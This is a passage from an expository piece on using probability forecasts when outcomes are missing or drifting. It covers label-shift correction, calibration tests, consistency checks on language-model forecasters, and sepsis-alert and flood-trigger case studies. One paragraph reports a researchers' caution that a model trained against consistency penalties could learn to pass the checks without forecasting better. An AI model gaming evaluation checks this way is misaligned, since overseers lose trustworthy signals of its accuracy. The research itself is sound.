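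so 0.7x = 0.14 and x = 0.2. Over 1,000 nights, there would be 200 frosts with 180 alarms and 800 mild nights with 160 alarms, for a total of 340. In general, the share of frosty nights is the alarm rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and Lipton and colleagues note that epidemiologists used the same approach in the 1960s.

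The formula fails if the alarm is equally likely before frosty and mild nights, because the alarm rate is then the same however common frost is. With more than two possible outcomes, there is one equation for each possible classification. According to *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025), these equations have a unique solution only if the patterns of observations for the different outcomes are linearly independent, meaning that no outcome's pattern is a weighted sum of the others.

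Label shift and calibration are different assumptions, and they can lead to different conclusions from the same data. Suppose that 10 percent of nights last season were frosty. The alarm would have sounded on 27 percent of nights, and frost would have followed on a third of the nights with an alarm and 1.4 percent of the nights without one. A forecaster would therefore give a frost probability of 0.33 after an alarm and 0.014 otherwise. This season the alarm sounds on 34 percent of nights.

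| Assumption | Frosty nights this season | Chance of frost after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The old forecasts are still calibrated | 12 percent | 33 percent |
| The alarm's error rates are unchanged | 20 percent | 53 percent |

For a grower who pays 50 a night for protection, the trigger is 0.5, so the two assumptions lead to different actions after an alarm. The record of alarms doesn't show which assumption is right, so the choice has to rest on how the forecasts come about. Lipton and colleagues consider label shift reasonable when the outcome causes the observations, as diseases cause symptoms.

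Under label shift, a decision maker can also keep up with continuing change. In *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider tasks such as identifying wild animals from sensor data, where the mix of species varies with place and season and nobody labels the data in time. The decision maker's regret, measured against the best model for each round, grows as V^(1/3) T^(2/3), where V is the total change in outcome frequencies and T is the number of rounds.

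*Online Label Shift* (Baby, Garg and colleagues, 2023) achieves the same rate for a wider range of classifiers by estimating the outcome frequencies directly. Each observation gives a crude estimate. For the frost alarm, the estimated share of frosty nights is 114 percent after an alarm and −29 percent after a silence. Neither is a possible share, but with alarms on 34 percent of nights they average to 20 percent. The method averages these estimates over recent rounds in which the frequencies seem to have changed little, then adjusts the classifier's probabilities to match. It doesn't require V as an input, and no method has a better worst-case rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

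The rate is the same as for the sliding window because in both cases the decision maker tracks drifting frequencies by averaging noisy observations, and has to balance chance errors against outdated data. But in label shift, the method still works when the order of outcomes is hostile, as long as V is small compared with T. It would estimate the share of events correctly in each long stable period, even if an adversary had chosen those shares.

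Both groups still need some outcomes, because they first measure the classifier's error rates on examples whose outcomes are known.

### When the error rates drift

The correction is exact only if the error rates are right. Suppose 20 percent of nights are still frosty, but the alarm's false-alarm rate has risen from 20 to 30 percent. The alarm now sounds on 18 + 24 = 42 percent of nights. A grower who still uses the old rates would calculate (0.42 − 0.2)/0.7, or about 31 percent frosty nights, although the frequency of frost hasn't changed.

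A real change can also go unnoticed. If the share of frosty nights rose to 30 percent while the detection rate fell from 90 to 67 percent, the alarm would still sound on 34 percent of nights, so the grower would conclude that 20 percent of nights were frosty, as before.

The estimate is more sensitive to errors in the assumed rates when the classifier is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the effect of these errors grows in proportion to 1/J, where J is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. For the frost alarm, J is 0.7, and a rise of 10 percentage points in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate by 11 points. The same rise would shift the estimate by 40 points for an alarm with 60 percent detection and 40 percent false alarms, where J is 0.2.

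Fiedler studies language models that grade other models' answers. A grader's error rates can differ between the models it grades, so measuring them once and using them for every model can mislead. On a set of biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using the same error rates for both led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. In simulations where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

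Estimates of how often rare events occur are especially sensitive to false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that the relative error depends on the false-alarm rate divided by the event's true frequency. If 1 percent of items violate policy and the detection rate is 90 percent, a rise in the false-alarm rate from 1 to 2 percent would more than double the corrected estimate, to 2.1 percent.

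### What a few outcomes are worth

Observing even a few outcomes can change these results. In the T/6 example, the outcomes in the first third are all the same, so someone who knows that the sequence is either the low or the high one can tell which it is from the first outcome. If they decide the first round by coin toss, their expected regret falls from 50 to 0.5.

Without such knowledge, the decision maker needs to see more outcomes. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004), in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*, studied learners that see feedback in only some rounds. With feedback in k of T rounds, the best possible regret against a fixed action is of order T/√k. Over a million rounds, 10,000 observations would therefore give a regret of about 0.01 per round, ignoring constants.

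Advice helps more if it comes before the decision. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) considers a learner who can ask for the best action before acting in k of T rounds and sees the losses only in those rounds. For large k, the regret is at most of order T²/k². With 100,000 queries in a million rounds, this is about 100, compared with about 3,200 for a learner who gets the same feedback but no advice.

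Observed outcomes are more valuable under drift, but they also go out of date. *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Li, 2025) considers K actions whose average payoffs change over time. The decision maker can see the payoff of the chosen action in at most B of the T rounds. Regret against the best action in each round is of order (KV)^(1/3) × T/B^(1/3), where V is now the total change in the actions' average payoffs. If the averages were fixed, regret would be of order T√(K/B). The table gives the regret per round for two actions and V = 1, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

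| Payoffs observed | Fixed payoffs | Drifting payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.126 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.058 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.027 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.013 |

Halving the regret takes four times as many observations when payoffs are fixed and eight times as many when they drift. No algorithm can beat the rate for drifting payoffs, and Li and Li's algorithm matches it only when B is well above T^(3/4), which is about 32,000 for a million rounds.

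A decision maker that uses all its observations early will miss later changes. Li and Li's algorithm therefore spreads them over the whole horizon, in batches at several time scales, and adds more when it falls behind an even pace. With 100,000 observations in a million rounds, it is very unlikely to go more than about 3,200 rounds without one. When the observed payoffs no longer fit its estimates, it restarts with new estimates.

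A bound for someone who has many forecasts and a few outcomes would have to combine Li and Li's approach, which doesn't use forecasts, with Guo and colleagues' approach, which doesn't use outcomes.

Suppose the grower with the frost alarm also puts a thermometer in the orchard on some nights. If 20 percent of nights are frosty, an estimate of that rate from n thermometer readings has a standard error of 0.4/√n. An estimate from n nights of alarms has a standard error of 0.68/√n, even when the alarm's error rates are known exactly. One thermometer reading therefore gives about as much information about the frost rate as three nights of alarms, and it stays accurate if the alarm's error rates drift. The grower should choose the nights at random, because readings taken only after an alarm would miss every frost that came without one.

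## Can forecasts be trusted or checked if outcomes never arrive?

Someone who never sees outcomes can sometimes show that forecasts are wrong, but can't show that they are right. If two forecasts contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Forecasts that keep swinging back and forth without becoming more certain are also suspect. But a forecaster can avoid both faults and still be badly mistaken. A decision rule that sees only forecasts has to assume they are calibrated, and even exact calibration leaves a forecaster room to steer decisions.

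### Steering decisions with calibrated forecasts

Suppose the true chance of frost is 0.5 on 10 percent of nights and 0 on the rest, and the forecaster knows which nights are which. As before, the grower's trigger is 0.1, protection costs 10, and an unprotected frost costs 100. If the forecaster reports the true chances, the grower protects on 10 nights in every 100 and pays 100 in total.

Now suppose the forecaster reports 0.05 every night. Frost comes on 5 nights in every 100, so the forecasts are calibrated. But they never reach the trigger, so the grower never protects the crop and the 5 frosts cost 500. The grower could calculate this cost correctly from the forecasts and still not know that a cost of 100 was possible.

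Pooling nights can also make the grower protect too often. A forecaster who sells frost covers could combine the 10 risky nights with 39 safe ones, report 5/49 (about 0.102) on all 49, and report 0 on the other 51. These forecasts are calibrated too, and the grower pays 490 to protect on 49 nights.

The grower's cost can't exceed 500 in either case, because best responding to calibrated forecasts does at least as well as any fixed action, and never protecting costs 500. So even if a calibrated forecaster withholds all the useful information it has, the grower does no worse than someone who knows only the base rate.

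Jain and Perchet (2026) prove in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* that a calibration test lets forecasts be vaguer than the truth but not sharper, because the forecaster's only freedom is to pool rounds with different true chances under one forecast. In their model, the forecaster knows the true chance in each round. The user sees outcomes and follows the forecasts as long as the record passes the test, and the forecaster incurs a large penalty for failing. If the process behind the events is statistically stable over time, each forecast must in the long run equal the average of the true chances pooled into it.

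In one example, an investment platform knows whether the chance of a good market is 5 or 95 percent, and the two are equally common. Precise forecasts improve its reputation, but vague ones keep users on the platform longer. For some weightings of the two aims, the platform does best by announcing 15 and 85 percent. It stays calibrated by swapping the two forecasts on one day in nine. Among the days when it announces 15 percent, eight have a 5 percent chance for every one with a 95 percent chance, so the average is 15 percent.

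The most such a forecaster can earn is the sender's payoff in Bayesian persuasion, a standard economic model in which a sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal. Jain and Perchet's forecaster makes no such commitment, but the calibration test has the same effect.

A user can also learn from outcomes instead of trusting the forecasts. Such a user treats each forecast as a label and, like the copies of Hedge described earlier, mostly chooses the action with the best record under that label. The forecaster can always earn at least as much against this user as against a trusting one, and sometimes more.

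In one example, the chance of the event is 20 percent in about half the rounds and 80 percent in the rest. The forecaster can earn at most 2 per round from a trusting user but about 2.55 (28/11) from a learner. To do this, the forecaster labels rounds "low" or "high" honestly for the first half of the game, then swaps the labels. The learner's totals still include the first half, so for most of the second half it responds to "low" as if the chance were between 25 and 50 percent, when it is 80 percent.

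With the payoffs in the example, the learner averages 5 per round, while someone who knew each round's chance would average 6.4. The learner still has no regret, because no rule that assigns one fixed action to each label would have averaged more than 5.

Both kinds of user need outcomes, either to run the calibration test or to update their totals. Someone who sees only forecasts would need a third party to run the test, and would still be exposed to pooling. A second calibrated forecaster helps more. If it reports 0.5 on the risky nights and 0 on the others, the robust rule follows it and ignores the forecaster who always reports 0.05.

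### Passing a test without knowing anything

A good calibration record doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything, since Foster and Vohra's randomised procedure produces one on any sequence of outcomes. Jain and Perchet recount that researchers first tried to design a test that could separate an expert who knows the true probabilities from one who doesn't, but got mostly negative results.

Alvaro Sandroni proved a general result in 2003 about tests with a fixed number of rounds. If someone who knows the true probabilities would pass such a test at least 95 percent of the time, whatever those probabilities are, then someone who knows only how the test works can also pass it at least 95 percent of the time, on every sequence of outcomes, by randomising their forecasts.

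The proof uses the minimax theorem in the same way as Hart's proof for calibration. A forecaster who knew how an opponent was randomising the outcomes could pass the test 95 percent of the time by reporting the true probabilities. The theorem implies that a single randomised strategy does as well against every opponent. The argument doesn't depend on what the test measures, so using a more sophisticated statistic doesn't prevent this.

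In 2008 Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests with no fixed end, provided the decision to reject a forecaster depends only on predictions about the rounds so far. Some tests do defeat ignorant forecasters, but they must use predictions conditional on data nobody has yet observed, such as the chance of frost on Friday if Wednesday and Thursday turn out mild. Nobody can run such a test on a forecaster who announces only the chance of frost for the coming night.

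In all these results the tester sees every outcome. A tester who doesn't see them has less evidence and can't do better.

A decision maker who best-responds to calibrated forecasts has no regret, whether the forecaster has real knowledge or a good randomising procedure. The danger with an ignorant forecaster who passes a calibration test is that the decision maker may pay for information the forecaster doesn't have, or trust the forecaster on questions where nobody checks calibration.

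### When some experts lie

Some experts may not try to be calibrated. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) studies how to combine reports when up to k of n experts are hostile. Each expert reports "low" or "high" once. The honest experts are equally accurate, but their errors may be related in any way. The hostile experts know the outcome and all the honest reports, and they can coordinate. The benchmark is someone who sees only the honest reports and knows how they are related.

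If the loss is the absolute difference between the combined forecast and the outcome, the best method is the truncated mean, which drops the k lowest and k highest reports and averages the rest. Suppose 7 of 10 experts say "high", 3 say "low", and up to 2 are hostile. Dropping two reports at each end leaves five "high" and one "low", so the combined forecast is 5/6.

The largest possible shortfall from the benchmark is e(1 − γ)/(1 − 2γ), where γ is the share of hostile experts and e is the honest experts' error rate. The table shows the values if the event happens half the time and honest experts are right 80 percent of the time.

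| Share of hostile experts | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 10 percent | 0.23 |
| 20 percent | 0.27 |
| 30 percent | 0.35 |
| 37.5 percent | 0.50 |

When 37.5 percent of the experts are hostile, the guarantee is no better than that of a constant forecast, and above that share the best method ignores the experts. Adding experts doesn't help if the hostile share stays the same. The decision maker also needs to know k, and the shortfall grows roughly in proportion to any error in k.

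Guo and Kong tried their methods on 100 image classifiers, each trained on a different random sample of 20,000 images, and added hostile classifiers that always contradicted the majority. A randomised version of the truncated mean and a simple majority vote were each right about 96 percent of the time. Following one classifier chosen at random did much worse as the number of hostile classifiers grew. The original classifiers were individually right about 85 percent of the time, so this is an easy case for any method that follows the majority.

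They also show that if the loss is squared error and nobody knows how accurate the honest experts are, the best method ignores all reports and announces the base rate. If the base rate is also unknown, the best method always announces 1/2. Both results hold even when every expert is honest.

When experts report probabilities instead of "low" or "high", a single liar can make the reports worthless. Suppose one honest expert knows the outcome and reports 0 or 1, the other honest experts know nothing and report 0.5, and the liar reports the opposite of the informed expert. Someone who can't tell the experts apart sees one 0, one 1 and the rest 0.5s, whatever the outcome. Their best forecast is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25, although they could have predicted the outcome exactly from the honest reports alone. The same is true for any number of honest experts.

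Repetition helps somewhat, because a long record of contradictory forecasts shows that at least one expert is miscalibrated. Without outcomes it can't show which.

### Checking forecasts against each other

The same idea works for one forecaster who answers several related questions. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested whether GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 gave logically consistent forecasts on 380 sets of questions about events years away. Each check produces a violation score between 0 and 1, and the table shows how often the score exceeded 0.2.

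| Check | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording the question doesn't change the forecast | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Totals never fall and record times never rise | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The newer model did better on every check, though only slightly on the last. Randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the large violations in the rewording check. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large violations of the first check fell to 2.9 percent, but those of the second rose to 17.3 percent. Reducing one kind of inconsistency didn't make the forecasts consistent overall.

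In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured violations of ten consistency checks on a common scale, the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60 percent chance, a trader can sell the forecaster a bet on each that pays $1 if that candidate wins, collect $1.20 in total, and pay out at most $1. The paper counts a violation as serious if it is at least as bad as giving an event a 50 percent chance and its opposite 60 percent. o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, had serious violations on 18 to 66 percent of the sets of questions, depending on the check.

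Paleka and colleagues also had outcomes for their questions, so they could test whether consistency is a sign of accuracy. For a check on conditional probabilities, the correlation between a model's violations and its Brier score was 0.92 on questions from prediction platforms and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. So some checks are much better indicators of accuracy than others. Part of the correlation arises because more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

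Another experiment suggests that consistency doesn't by itself make forecasts accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until they fit together. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. This matters for proposals to use the trader's profit as a penalty in training, like the one in Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026). Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better, and the checks would then no longer indicate accuracy.

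Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied a more complete test to 15 recent models. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. They gave each model 60 days of returns for a stock and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 related events the next day. They then used a linear program to find the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked. One model gave two neighbouring ranges of returns probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 but gave the combined range 0.8167. A trader who buys bets on the two ranges and sells a bet on the combined range is guaranteed a profit of 0.011 per dollar.

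This profit also measures how far the forecasts are from being consistent. If it is 0.01, at least one forecast has to change by a percentage point or more to make the whole set consistent. The average profit over 100 cases ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Models ranked in nearly the same order by consistency as by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the most and least accurate models differed by a factor of almost 100 in consistency and only about 10 percent in Brier score, so a large gap in consistency may mean only a small gap in accuracy.

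The result also depends on how the questions are asked. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B at once, its inconsistency almost vanished. Irrelevant remarks, such as one about a phone battery at 70 percent, increased the inconsistency. For returns 2, 5 and 10 years ahead, which nobody can yet check, the average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the next-day figure.

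### Checking how forecasts change

Forecasters often revise a probability p several times before the event, and the revisions provide another check. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, prove that if a forecaster updates correctly, the expected sum of squared revisions equals the expected fall in p(1 − p). The value of p(1 − p) measures uncertainty and is highest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

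The proof is short. If a forecaster expected the next forecast, p′, to be higher than p on average, the current forecast should already be higher. So the expected value of p′ is p, and the expected squared revision is

E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − p².

The expected fall in uncertainty is (p − p²) − (E[p′] − E[p′²]), which also equals E[p′²] − p². The same holds for every later revision, so the totals are equal.

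Suppose a forecast gives frost a probability p of 0.2 a week ahead, so its uncertainty, p(1 − p), is 0.16. Midweek the forecast will rise to 0.5 with probability 0.4 or fall to 0 with probability 0.6. The expected squared revision is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.06. Average uncertainty falls by the same amount, to 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. If the forecast then moves to 0 or 1, uncertainty falls to zero. However many revisions there are, their squares add up to at most 0.16 on average, because uncertainty can't fall below zero.

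A single forecast can break this limit by chance, since a jump from 0.2 to 1 has a square of 0.64, but the average over many nights should stay within it. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.2 and switches between 0.2 and 0.4 seven times before each night. The squared revisions add up to 0.28 per night, while uncertainty rises from 0.16 to 0.24. Correct updating doesn't produce this pattern on average, and the grower can detect it without knowing whether frost ever came.

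A violation alone doesn't identify its cause. The forecaster may be overreacting to weak evidence, or may be updating correctly from a starting belief that was wrong. Random noise in the stated probabilities also increases the sum of squared revisions. If each stated forecast contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, every revision adds 0.005 to the expected total. Thirty revisions then add 0.15, almost as much as the limit of 0.16 for a forecast that starts at 0.2. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies this test to AI agents, accounts for such noise.

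A related test checks the direction of revisions instead of their size. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured how strongly a language model's current belief predicts its next revision. The slope should be zero, and a positive slope means that high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, reinforcing the model's existing opinion. They tested six models on forecasting questions, debates about values and decisions on academic papers, with three kinds of instructions. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and instructions.

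On forecasting questions, the slope averaged 0.037 per reasoning step. A belief that started at 0.8 would rise by about 0.02 per step relative to one that started at 0.3, and the drift adds up over a long chain of reasoning. Steeper slopes went with worse Brier scores. At a slope of about 0.04, the forecasts were worse than always forecasting 50 percent. He and colleagues used a second model to estimate the belief at each step from the written reasoning, rather than asking the original models for probabilities, so the scores partly depend on the second model's estimates.

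### Scoring forecasters against each other

Consistency and revision checks can find errors but give forecasters little reason to work hard on a question that nobody will resolve. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose paying forecasters for how well they predict other forecasters' forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to converge on.

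Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that did have outcomes. Forecasters randomly assigned to it were as accurate as forecasters scored on the outcomes themselves, and both groups beat a control group. Reciprocal scoring can therefore motivate people about as well as real outcomes do, at least on questions like those in the experiment.

The incentive's weakness is easiest to see when the score is the squared distance from the others' average. If everyone else reports 0.2, the best report is 0.2, whatever the evidence. A forecaster with a private thermometer who believes the chance is 0.5 would be penalized 0.09 for reporting that. The method therefore rewards forecasters for using evidence they expect others to share and discourages them from using evidence that only they have. It also can't detect an error that all the forecasters make.

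### A forecaster who always says 0.2

Imagine a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather and treats each night as an independent draw with a 0.2 chance of frost. Asked about the opposite event, this forecaster says 0.8. The chance of frost on both of two given nights is 0.04, and the chance of frost on at least one of them is 0.36. These answers fit together perfectly, so they pass all ten of Paleka and colleagues' checks and leave a trader no guaranteed profit. (Answering 0.2 to literally every question would fail, because an event and its opposite would add up to 0.4.)

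The forecaster also passes the revision test because the forecast never changes, so the squared revisions and the fall in uncertainty are both zero. If several forecasters all used this method, each would get a perfect reciprocal score.

None of these results depends on how often frost actually occurs. If frost comes on 2 percent of nights, the original grower protects every night for 10, when never protecting would cost an average of 2. A grower who pays 50 for protection, and so has a trigger of 0.5, never protects. If frost comes on 90 percent of nights, that grower loses an average of 90 a night, when protecting would cost 50. As with the earlier pairs of worlds, no check that uses only forecasts can distinguish the two frequencies. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, in which a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is perfectly consistent.

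Outcomes would turn the revision test into a test of calibration. Each outcome can be treated as one last revision, to 1 after a frost and to 0 after a mild night. If frost comes on a share q of nights, the average squared revision from 0.2 is 0.64q + 0.04(1 − q), or 0.04 + 0.6q. Uncertainty always falls by 0.16. The average squared revision equals this fall only if q = 0.2, which is what calibration requires.

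When the outcomes that matter stay hidden, the best evidence is often the forecaster's record on similar questions that did resolve. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends using reciprocal scores alongside ordinary accuracy scores for this reason. A decision maker who relies on that record has to assume that the forecaster is equally reliable on questions that never resolve, and can't confirm this from the forecasts alone.

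## How have forecast-triggered rules behaved when conditions changed?

Hospitals and aid agencies use rules that call for action when a forecast passes a preset level, and researchers have checked some of these rules against outcomes. Many US hospitals have alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In Bangladesh, aid agencies have released money before a flood. In both cases, researchers found problems that they could not have found from the forecasts alone.

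Three parts of a system that acts on forecasts can drift. The inputs drift when, for example, a hospital starts admitting sicker patients. The forecasting model drifts when an upgrade changes the score the same patient would get. The link between forecast and outcome drifts when the event follows a given score more or less often than before. Someone who sees only forecasts may notice the first two kinds of drift but can't always tell them apart, and can't see the third.

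### An alert that missed two cases in three

Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. A score of 6 or more triggered an alert.

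| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

Sepsis occurred in 12 percent of the stays with an alert and 5.4 percent of those without one. Under the cost-loss rule from the orchard example, this alert is useful only if examining a patient costs between 5.4 and 12 percent of the loss it would prevent. The hospital should examine everyone if examinations cost less than that and no one if they cost more.

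Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the 843 patients. The alert identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one such patient for every 38 alerts.

Epic had reported that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis would score higher than one without it 76 to 83 percent of the time. The figure at Michigan was 63 percent. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis cases from billing records and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Drift caused none of these problems, and a hospital would not have found them by looking only at the scores.

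### More alerts from fewer patients

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts as COVID-19 reached four health systems. They used the same threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
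| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Cancelled elective surgery caused part of the increase in the share by leaving sicker patients on the wards. But having fewer patients could not have increased the number of alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, the original 953 alerts would have amounted to only 14 percent of the remaining 6,634 patients. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from higher scores.

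The counts don't show how many of these patients had sepsis, and the study didn't measure accuracy. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, after its nurses reported too many alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The inputs had drifted too. Staff could recognise that the relationship had changed because they were treating the patients. Someone who assumed label shift, with the alert's error rates unchanged, would instead have concluded from the counts that sepsis had become much more common.

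Monitoring the inputs doesn't reliably reveal such a change. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. A positive result on older tests almost always meant a heart attack, but newer, more sensitive tests are also positive in other conditions. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* monitored hospital data and found no shift when two hospitals adopted the more sensitive test. It did detect shifts at another hospital when the frequency of two other blood tests changed.

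Performance can also decline slowly. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019, with a trigger at 10 percent risk. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have on patients from its training period.

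### The same score in different hospitals

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its model, which each hospital system can fine-tune on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. They set each health system's threshold so that the alert caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

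| Health system | Threshold score | Encounters with sepsis | Sepsis among patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory | 37 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. At the same 60 percent detection rate, sepsis occurred in only 7 to 14 percent of patients with an alert from the first version. But a threshold that works at one hospital can detect too few cases at another. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have detected fewer than 60 percent of its cases.

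The 60 percent also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model has no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alert caught only about 42 percent of all cases before onset.

The number of cases also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 encounters and found 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. Forecasts that predicted the right total under the first definition would predict about two and a half times the actual total under the third. A change of definition can look like a change in the link even if patients' health stays the same. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift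 in Artificial Intelligence”* describes how new US billing rules led to a 2.8-fold increase in recorded severe sepsis almost overnight.

### Setting a flood trigger from past forecasts

Aid agencies usually choose a trigger by checking how it would have performed in past years. *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* describes how the Uganda Red Cross uses past floods to define a dangerous water level, then picks a forecast probability based on how often it is willing to act "in vain". The chosen probability can differ between actions, partly because some protect people for longer than others.

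*Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* (Hassan, 2021) explains how agencies set a trigger for the Jamuna river. Surveys had shown that when the river rises 1 metre above the government's danger level, water reaches the floors of many houses and people have to leave. In 55 years of records, the river reached that height about once every 10 years. The national five-day forecast is typically off by 15 to 30 centimetres, so the agencies set the trigger lower, at 0.85 metres above the danger level.

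They also added an earlier trigger for getting ready, based on the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), which forecasts river flow worldwide. This trigger requires a forecast, 10 days ahead, of at least a 50 percent chance that the flow will exceed 100,000 cubic metres per second for three days.

Hassan compared GloFAS's simulated flows since 1987 with recorded water levels. The early trigger had two hits (1988 and 2019), three false alarms (1995, 2003 and 2004) and three misses (2013, 2016 and 2017). 60 percent of its alarms were false, and it caught 40 percent of the floods. After a miss, the five-day forecast can still trigger the release of the money, but the agencies have less time to prepare.

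The system worked in 2020. The early trigger fired on 4 July and the second on 11 July, when the national forecast predicted that the river would reach the trigger level on 15 July. The river reached that level on 14 July and stayed above it for six and a half days. More than 220,000 people had received help before the water reached life-threatening levels.

With 2020 included, the early trigger has three hits, three false alarms and three misses, so one flood brought both the share of false alarms and the share of floods caught to 50 percent. Hossain, Cloke and colleagues (2023), in *A decision-led evaluation approach for flood forecasting system developments*, asked forecast users in Bangladesh what they would accept. Their limits for humanitarian aid were at most 50 percent false alarms and at least 50 percent of floods caught. The early trigger would fail both limits on the record up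 to 2019 and just meet them with 2020 included, although the limits were meant for a less extreme flood and a longer warning of 15 days. The record has too few floods to show whether the trigger is good enough.

The definition of a hit also depends on the action. In the same survey, a flood could come up to 10 days late and still count as a hit for aid deliveries, but only two days late for evacuations. *The prophet's rite of passage* similarly notes that a medical alarm that sounds 20 seconds before a cardiac arrest is correct but too late for an ambulance.

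### When the river or the model changes

The river passed the 0.85-metre trigger level in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020. Even if the chance were one in five each year, and the years were independent, this would happen in less than 1 percent of five-year periods. The evidence is a little weaker than this calculation implies, because Hassan chose the period after seeing the data. Hassan suggests that climate change and silt in the river channel may be responsible. The once-in-10-years level is 20 centimetres higher when calculated from only the years since 1991 than when calculated from the full record.

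The agencies had chosen a trigger level that was both rare and harmful. Because of drift, that level is no longer rare, though it is still harmful. Raising the trigger by 20 centimetres would make payouts rare again, but the houses would still flood at the old level.

An upgrade to the forecasting model can also change how a trigger behaves, even if the river stays the same. GloFAS overestimates flows in Bangladesh. Hossain and colleagues put the one-in-five-year flow on the Brahmaputra (the Jamuna's name upstream) at 75,000 cubic metres per second in the observed record and 93,000 in GloFAS. The system therefore issues a flood warning when a forecast is unusually high compared with its own simulated past, so a constant bias cancels out.

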